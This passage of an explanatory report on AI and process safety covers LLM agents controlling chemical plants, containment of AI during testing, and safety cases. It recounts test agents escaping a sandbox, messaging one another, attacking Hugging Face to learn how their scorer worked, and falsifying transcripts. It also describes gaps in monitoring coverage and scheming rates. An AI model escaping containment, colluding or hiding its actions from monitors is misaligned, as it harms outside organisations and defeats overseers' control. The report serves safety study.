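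The plant was invented, with altered chemistry and safety limits that did not come from a hazard study. The simulator that checked the commands was an exact copy of the simulated plant and had access to its true condition, and no real company could build such a simulator for its own plant. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so chance could easily explain a difference of one or two stops.

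They also paused the plant while the agent was thinking. The reflux pump returns liquid to the top of the column, and in the scenario where only this pump failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. The monitoring software needed up to two minutes to detect this kind of failure, and Mistral 7B with the simulation check then took nearly seven minutes per decision on average. In a running plant, the command would probably have arrived too late.

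The experiment measured stops and costs, not casualties. Stops, at an assumed $20,000 each, made up about 90% of the $399,000 loss without agents. In four scenarios the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single command available to the agent could keep the plant within its limits. An orderly shutdown would have been the safest choice there, but it would have counted as a failure. The results do not show whether such agents would make a fatal accident more or less likely.

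### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five allied countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian agencies that led the work, write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that language models can give operators plausible but false information.

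The agencies also warn about drift, in which a model gets less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. For example, a controller trained when a heat exchanger was clean may misjudge how much cooling it has once the exchanger is dirty. The controller at ENEOS apparently coped with temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in feedstock, but operators elsewhere can't infer from this how their own controllers will perform over time.

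Like Bainbridge, the agencies warn that operators may lose the skills they need when the automation fails. At ENEOS, people used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, but someone hired since 2022 may never have done so on an ordinary shift. A plant could have each crew run the tower by hand for a few hours a month, though this would use some extra steam.

The last of these warnings is that AI can couple actions more tightly and so make cascading failures more likely. A controller that saves energy can have the same effect, because reusing more waste heat makes one unit depend more on another and running closer to a limit leaves people less time to respond.

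The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. ENEOS and Aramco seem to have gone beyond this, since their controllers move valves without waiting for approval. This isn't necessarily reckless, because an operator who has to approve a small valve movement every few minutes will probably stop examining each one. Fixed limits and working interlocks may protect the plant better than requiring approval.

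The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) says in its summary that companies should add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, and should send plant data out to a separate AI system where appropriate. If data can flow only out of the plant, the AI cannot open a valve, though it can still give bad advice.

### Why the safety instrumented system must stay separate

An independent safety instrumented system can protect people from an AI controller's mistakes even if nobody understands why the controller made them. Suppose a learned controller pushes a reactor past its safe limits once a year, and the safety instrumented system fails on 1% of demands. The expected frequency of an unprotected event is then 0.01 a year. If the controller can also change the safety system's settings, and disables it in one in ten of these events, the frequency rises about elevenfold, to 0.1 + (0.9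 × 0.01), or 0.109 a year.

If the safety system is separate from the controller, the company mainly needs to know how often the controller causes trouble, which it can count. Otherwise the company also has to know when the controller might disable the protection, which is much harder to find out.

The AI must therefore have no way to alter the safety system's sensors, logic or valves, even indirectly through a maintenance computer or a supervisor's open login like the one operators used at Institute. In OperAItor, the safety functions acted after the agent's commands and could override them. The fixed rules alone would have been a weaker defense, since they blocked deliberately inadmissible proposals in 12 of 20 cases in a separate test.

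People can still attack a safety system that the AI cannot access. In 2017, attackers used malicious software called Triton to tamper with the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant. A separate system also protects only against the hazards its designers considered, so a high-temperature trip did not protect the overcooled reactor.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Using AI as the safety instrumented system would be much harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on less than 1% of demands, the upper limit for SIL 2, engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row. For SIL 3, they would need about 3,000. The tests would also have to represent the emergencies the plant might face, and most plants have records of only a few.

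Engineers do not yet have a settled standard for letting AI systems act in hazardous plants. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three situations: AI is part of a safety function, a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls (as at ENEOS), or engineers use AI to design safety functions. The certification company Nemko points out that the document sets no mandatory requirements.

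ISO/IEC is developing a more formal series, TS 22440. It registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Carmakers already have a published document on AI safety in road vehicles, PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). The December 2025 guidance notes that most current AI standards suit office computing better than plants.

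A company can still use the ordinary functional safety standards for a conventional safety system that protects an AI-controlled unit. If it wants to use AI in the safety function itself, it has little to judge the design against, and a certificate for the surrounding hardware would not show that the AI design is adequate.

### Treating a model update as a change

A new model version needs the same kind of review as any other change to the plant. OperAItor reports five stops with GPT-5 nano and eight with Qwen3 8B under the same fixed rules.

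*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the model version and logging it with every decision. This matters most for models that run on a provider's computers, because the provider may change them without notice. The paper also recommends replaying a set of recorded faults before each update and judging the new version by whether its commands pass the checks, not by whether its wording matches the old version's. The format of the model's output should stay fixed, because changing it can break the software that reads the output.

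The plant can also change while the model stays the same. Yokogawa reports that the ENEOS controller kept working after workers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which is encouraging, but it might not keep working after the next modification. A newer version of the OperAItor simulator changes the range of one steam valve and the limits on some set points, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that scores may change as a result.

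A company could use a table like this to decide what to retest.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model version | Recorded faults, several runs each because a language model's answers can vary, with all the checks in place |
| The model's instructions, its tools or the checks | The same faults, and whether forbidden commands still fail |
| A pump, valve or sensor | The simulator against the modified plant, then the model on the simulator |
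| The feedstock or product | Whether the new conditions fall within the training data |
| The model's authority, for example from advice to control | The hazard study, the fixed limits and the way back to conventional control |

After these tests, the new version can run alongside the old one for a few weeks without controlling anything, while engineers examine the cases where their outputs differ. A period of operator approval like the one at ENEOS could come next. Both steps take time, but a plant rarely needs an urgent update if the existing version works.

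To roll back an update, the company needs a copy of the old model with its settings and instructions. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the company can only go back to conventional control, without AI. Staff should practice switching to conventional control, partly because the conventional controller has to start from the valve's current position, or the valve may jump and disturb the process. An old model may not suit a plant that has changed since the model last ran, so in an emergency it is usually better to switch to conventional control first and restore the old model later.

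CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to set thresholds for returning to control without AI. For a distillation tower, engineers might switch the AI off if the liquid level stays more than 10% from its target for five minutes, if two level gauges disagree, if the feed falls outside the range of the training data, or if an interlock trips. These figures are invented for illustration. Engineers should choose the real thresholds before the AI takes control, and software outside the AI should check whether they have been crossed.

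The AI should not hand a failing process straight to a person, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The plant could first cut the tower's feed and hold the tower steady under conventional control. If the tower won't stay steady, or nobody on the shift has run it by hand recently, the plant should shut it down.

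## Containing AI systems during training and testing

An AI system can do damage before it is deployed. Companies that develop advanced AI test how well their models can break into computers. They run these tests in a sandbox, a group of computers meant to be isolated from the outside world. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got out of a sandbox at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. A process safety engineer would call this a loss of containment and ask which barriers had failed.

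### From the first sighting to the disclosure

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it gives customers to measure the most its models could do. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, which did most of the damage.

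| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents that should have worked alone left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently did not know about the messages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
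| July 4–5 | Agent traffic crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this until after July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it |
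| July 19–21 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day |

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They took some private data and four private code collections.

The July 19 alert came from a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

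### Scale and motive

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

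The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw did not let an attacker in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer did not check how the data was obtained, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

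In its technical report, OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents searched online for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks would have been a simple way to reduce the hazard, but it is hard to remove them all because a task that looks impossible may only be too difficult for current models. OpenAI is now also training models to report a broken task or stop by rewarding them when they do.

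The outside investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI software to read them, though they say the software was often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

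The U.S. Chemical Safety Board doesn't need the company's invitation to investigate, and its investigations often take more than a year. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and expects these investigations could take weeks or months.

### Familiar failures

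The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that supplied it. They used that service both to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The barriers meant to keep the agents apart and offline both depended on this service, so this was a common-cause failure. The beta-factor calculation shows why adding more barriers that depended on the service would have helped little.

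In early July OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about but kept the service. Agents got back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online. The rebuild also erased the old message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while that board existed, and it thinks the training rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The rebuilt service ran the same model, so its agents may still have had that tendency.

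OpenAI also had monitors that could have raised the alarm by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flagging signs of cheating or intrusion. According to OpenAI, the monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. The company had considered the other uses riskier, partly because they could involve access to sensitive systems and networks. Presumably the sandbox made the tests look safer. If so, OpenAI treated one barrier as a reason to leave out another, much as the HAZOP team at Institute relied on an interlock and decided the vessel needed no more protection. OpenAI had to turn off the safeguards that block hacking to measure hacking ability, but a monitor that only read the chain of thought would not have spoiled the measurement.

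People investigated the June 27 alert and found that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to move around the network. OpenAI has not explained why the investigators let the test continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the alert may have seemed normal, like the high-level alarm at Texas City, which operators disregarded because normal startups set it off.

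A written rule could have made the decision easier, for example by requiring the run to stop after any activity outside an agent's own sandbox until someone explained it. Stopping a computer test wastes some time and computing power, but no material keeps reacting afterward.

People at OpenAI had therefore seen signs of the problem at least three times before the attack, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but nobody seems to have connected them. Similarly, on Piper Alpha, two accurate permits each described part of what was wrong with one pump. A register of impaired barriers could have helped here too. If someone had recorded in May that agents could communicate and reach the internet, the people restarting the tests on July 7 would have had to show that both problems were fixed.

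The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. They connected the agents to the break-in three days later, when OpenAI found login details in the agents' files and Hugging Face had already replaced those details because of the break-in.

### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which its models attacked outside websites and systems or took unapproved actions on them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

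Unlike OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents live internet access. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The agents' instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. In process safety terms, those instructions were an administrative control, because they worked only if the agents followed them. On August 3, nine days after the test began, the Institute told OpenAI that agents had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope.

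The Institute identified 19 such events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another company. OpenAI's account does not compare how often each company's models ran, so these counts do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is safer.

In both the UK test and the July test at OpenAI, people had switched off safeguards to measure hacking ability. A test of a dangerous ability may therefore need stronger outer barriers than ordinary use does. The July incident also involved hundreds of agents working together, which these shorter accounts of other escapes do not describe.

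### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed the immediate hazard. It stopped ExploitGym, cut the sandboxes off from the shared service, and by July 25 had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI then began rebuilding the barriers, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. The new isolation is meant to stop agents from reaching the internet by defeating any single sandbox or supporting service. Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

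The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so the process should take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed many hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and it is unclear whether the network scanning on June 27 would have counted as one. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds.

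On September 20, a model in training escaped containment again, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1 without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that agents now practice on saved copies of web pages.

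| Measure | Known cost | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Substantial engineering work and delays, with no figure | A model still escaped in September |
| Wider monitoring | Computing equal to about 20% of the model use it covers | OpenAI estimates that it would have warned staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Pausing after an uncleared alert | No figure in OpenAI's August accounts | No results in those accounts |
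| Pausing training | Two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the fall | It gave engineers time for repairs |
| Training without live internet | Building an offline copy of part of the web | Too recent to judge |

If monitoring everything added 20% to the computing that a company's work requires, the company would get about 17% less work done with a fixed amount of computing (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). This is a large reduction, though OpenAI notes that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work.

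The estimate that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning is probably optimistic. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they could be expected to detect the same behavior in old transcripts. A fairer test would use an escape that the monitor's developers had never seen.

METR and Redwood Research also reviewed the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents as it stood on July 21. They found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of activity by the more capable agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time. It says it has fixed the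 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

Training without the internet is closer to inherently safer design, since it removes a connection instead of guarding it. But OpenAI kept some connections to services for logging, measuring performance and checking identities. It then had teams of its own agents look for ways out, a practice called red-teaming. In almost every one of these services, the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes agents escaping from reinforced sandboxes and communicating between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other.

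OpenAI says it repaired what the agents found. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it adds that they discovered no easy way to get online that its monitors would have missed. That does not rule out a difficult way, and the July agents were very persistent.

OpenAI plans to keep live internet access off until its safeguards improve enough. It has not said which improvements would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If the company doesn't write a criterion in advance, it may have to decide whether to restore access while a competitor is about to release something.

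The latest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). OpenAI now accepts that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. It has also introduced safety cases and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that the company is willing to accept delays, but not how likely another escape is.

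### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Crews can test a pipe for leaks with a harmless gas because gas under pressure will escape through any hole. Gas escaping through one hole doesn't help the rest escape through another, but in July, once one agent had found a way through the containment, it could tell hundreds of others.

This makes agents' average behavior a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when agents have the instructions and software that OpenAI provides to customers. A 100-fold drop would reduce 700 attackers to about seven. But a single agent started the main message board, so seven might still be dangerous if other agents could still read their messages.

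Unlike liquid leaking from a tank, software can also be copied without reducing the original. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, then found another version in use and shut that down on July 29. Later agents can also use what earlier ones discovered. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service.

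Testing is also less reliable for AI agents than for sugar syrup, which reacts the same way whether or not a chemist is watching. The July agents reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them and looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records. It would be useful to know whether they do, because a monitor that reads a false log will miss what the agent did.

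In other respects, software is easier to contain than a chemical. A company can stop an agent at once, whereas heat kept building up at Three Mile Island after the reactor shut down. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

Investigators can also replay an AI incident with different safeguards, whereas nobody can repeat the Givaudan explosion with a larger relief valve. OpenAI built a new test from the incident to compare safeguards. Such a replay is not exact, because a model's answers vary and hundreds of agents reacting to one another may behave differently each time. OpenAI also searched millions of past runs for similar behavior. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents,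 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A chemical company could seldom trace its past leaks so widely.

A company can use its models to search for gaps in containment before an escape, as OpenAI did in September. This works only if the red-teaming models are at least as good at finding gaps as the models the company wants to contain, and if they report what they find.

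### What the incidents show about mass casualties

None of these accounts reports an injury. In July the agents took data, code and login details from a company that hosts AI models, and nothing in their messages suggests they wanted to hurt anyone.

An escape from a test environment is the first step on one of the two routes to mass casualties described earlier. Such escapes have now happened, but these incidents did not test the later steps, such as getting past a plant's trips and relief valves or passing dangerous knowledge to someone able and willing to use it.

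The agents' motive is only partly reassuring. If agents will attack a company to learn how a test is scored, they might attack a more dangerous target for an equally trivial reason. Some agents refused to take part, and one agent called the attack "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

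OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, since the agents defeated the isolation and attacked another company without anyone directing them to. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks it might be the last warning shot we get, but the events of July can't confirm that forecast about future models.

More escapes without casualties would be only weak evidence of safety, as were the shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger's last launch. Break-ins at ordinary companies would also be weak evidence about the risk at chemical plants, because most organizations hold nothing that could kill large numbers of people.

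## Judging whether the case for safety is good enough

The people who run a hazardous system have to convince others that it is safe enough to use. In several industries they do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

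### What a safety case contains

A safety case for a whole plant can run to many volumes, but each piece has the same parts. Those parts might look like this for a reactor's relief valve.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the reaction runs away, the valve keeps the pressure below the vessel's limit |
| Argument | The pressure cannot reach the limit if gas can leave as fast as it forms, and the opening is large enough for the fastest rate in the tests |
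| Evidence | Laboratory tests on a sealed sample; the calculation of the opening; inspection records |
| Assumptions | The sample matches what workers put in the vessel |
| Conditions that void the case | A new ingredient; a change to the vent pipe; an overdue inspection |

Writers of a safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI safety case for this omission. It offers evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports that claim. A low score on a hacking test supports it only if the test was at least as hard as a real attack and the system performed as well as it could.

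The last row of the table matters most after the plant has started running. Givaudan assumed that only one of its recipes decomposed dangerously. If a safety case had listed that assumption, whoever copied the small relief valve onto two more reactors in 2021 could have checked it.

### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster led Britain to make safety cases compulsory on its oil platforms. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, so a company could comply and still overlook a danger the rules did not mention. Cullen wanted each operator to identify its own major hazards and show a regulator how it would control them. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

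Regulations followed in 1992, and companies could no longer operate a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The general test in British safety law is whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

When Nancy Leveson reviewed the literature on safety cases in 2011, she found plenty of opinion but hardly any evidence of their effect. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 38 years since, but this is weak evidence, since the shuttle also flew safely before Challenger. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell over the following two decades, though not steadily, but other things changed at the same time. For example, the government had already required emergency valves on pipelines in 1989. There was also no similar group of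 platforms without safety cases for comparison.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel touched a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence.

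The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Its writers had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated writing the case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed the case over with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without having read BAE's reports.

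Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", partly because someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. A company can get some of the same benefit by having someone else write the strongest case against the system.

### What clean test runs can show

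Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing a failure.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
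|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

One failure in 10,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 300 to about 470 in a million. Developers who fix the fault cannot simply discard the failed run and count the other 9,999, because those runs tested the old version.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that this approach is impractical for very low failure rates. Aircraft regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years with one computer and 34 years with 10,000.

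Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program so that one version can catch another's mistakes, because the calculation then depends on the versions failing independently. To confirm that, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which is as rare as the event they could not measure in the first place. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Leveson, many of the 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs, far more often than independence would predict.

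Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, considered how far testing should change someone's mind. For a person who starts with almost no opinion about a system, one standard calculation gives the chance that it will survive another s hours, after t hours without a failure, as

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. By the same calculation, someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will more likely than not run for a million hours must already have believed, before the test, that it would more likely than not run for 999,000. Almost all of their confidence would come from something other than the test, such as the simplicity of the design.

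A company can sometimes combine several barriers so that no single one needs such a low failure rate. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that a barrier fails less than 1% of the time. If three such barriers failed independently, which these tests don't show, all three would fail together on about one demand in a million.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the tests never included, and the system always fails on them. It could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail 10,000 times in a million uses, more than 30 times the rule's upper bound of 300.

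An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. The bound then rises from 300 to 3,000 failures in a million. If it recognizes every test, the runs show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Runs are also not independent if their agents can communicate. If one agent finds a way out and tells the others, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, a thousand runs may provide only one independent test of the containment.

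### The York critique of AI safety cases

AI researchers took up safety cases around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think the AI version of the safety case has lost much of what made the original useful. They object mainly to its timing. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design, and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests have not found anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions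 made throughout their development. Tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

If developers began the safety case earlier, they could use it to record why they kept certain weapons-related material out of the training data. It could also make managers consider, before building anything, whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

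The critique also points out that nobody has settled which harms an AI safety case should cover. One influential proposal covers catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, it is unclear whether this counts as a hazard from the start or only once it could cause damage on that scale.

The risk of extinction is even harder to judge, because if its severity is infinite, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh any benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the British test of what is "reasonably practicable" would help. The test would at least give companies a procedure, but each company would have to decide how much of its own money is too much to spend on reducing a risk to everyone else.

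The York researchers seem right about timing, but AI is harder to predict than the aircraft they compare it with. An engineer can calculate fairly well how a thicker fan blade will behave, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do. Developers will therefore still depend heavily on tests of the finished model, which have all the limits described above. The critique cites a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that cut a model's rate of scheming, or secretly working against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but if the remaining rate were close to 1% in ordinary use, the model would still scheme in nearly 10,000 of every million tasks.

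### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

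The documents would cover how the training discourages bad behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track how often models recognize tests, and set a level at which this blocks progress. That would address one problem with the 3/n rule, as long as developers can tell when a model recognizes a test.

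The proposal's review process would have helped with the Nimrod. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan to pause all affected runs.

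The main weakness is that the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, mainly covers models it has released. Because separate documents cover separate stages, someone has to check for gaps between them, as someone needed to with the two permits for one pump on Piper Alpha.

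In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the list a big improvement but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it. Process safety engineers treat demands on a trip or relief valve in much the same way. Counting attempts would give OpenAI more data than counting only successful escapes.

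### A short case for one agent

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent decide how fast liquid B enters the cooled reactor described in earlier sections. The company claims that the agent will cause the reactor to burst no more than once in 100,000 years. The argument has four steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest:** the agent pushes the reactor past its safe limits no more than once in ten years | 6,000 simulated batches without a failure | A new model version or recipe |
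| The agent cannot alter the automatic trip | Separate equipment with no connection to the agent, and failed attempts to reach it from the agent's account | Someone connects a maintenance computer to both |
| The trip stops the feed in time in 99% of cases | Realistic tests from the sensor to the valve | An overdue test |
| The relief valve copes with 99% of the rest | Laboratory tests on the mixture and inspections of the valve | A new ingredient or a blocked vent |

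The numbers multiply to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00001 a year, which just meets the target.

If the plant runs 200 batches a year, once in ten years means once in 2,000 batches. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 6,000 batches without trouble, or 30 years of production. The company would almost certainly use a simulator instead. The step would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the plant on its worst days, and a simulator would not include a reaction that nobody had measured. If the agent actually causes trouble once a year, the reactor will burst ten times as often as the company claims.

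More simulations would share the simulator's errors, so the company would probably do better to add the low-temperature trip described earlier and fit the feed pipe with a plate that has a small hole in it. The plate limits how fast B can enter, regardless of what the agent commands, and an inspector can check the size of the hole with a gauge.

### Who should check the case

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
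|---|---|---|
| The company | It knows the system best and can look at any time | It pays for any delay, and its staff may be under pressure to approve, as at Boeing |
| An auditor the company pays | It can compare several companies | It may want the company to hire it again |
| A regulator | It can refuse permission or order changes | It has few inspectors and depends on what the company tells them; OSHA had visited Texas City without recognizing the danger |
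| An independent accident investigator | It has no earlier approval to defend | It usually arrives after people have been hurt, and may only be able to make recommendations |

These weaknesses differ enough that using several kinds of checker makes sense. But the checkers can all fail for the same reason if they rely on the same document from the company.

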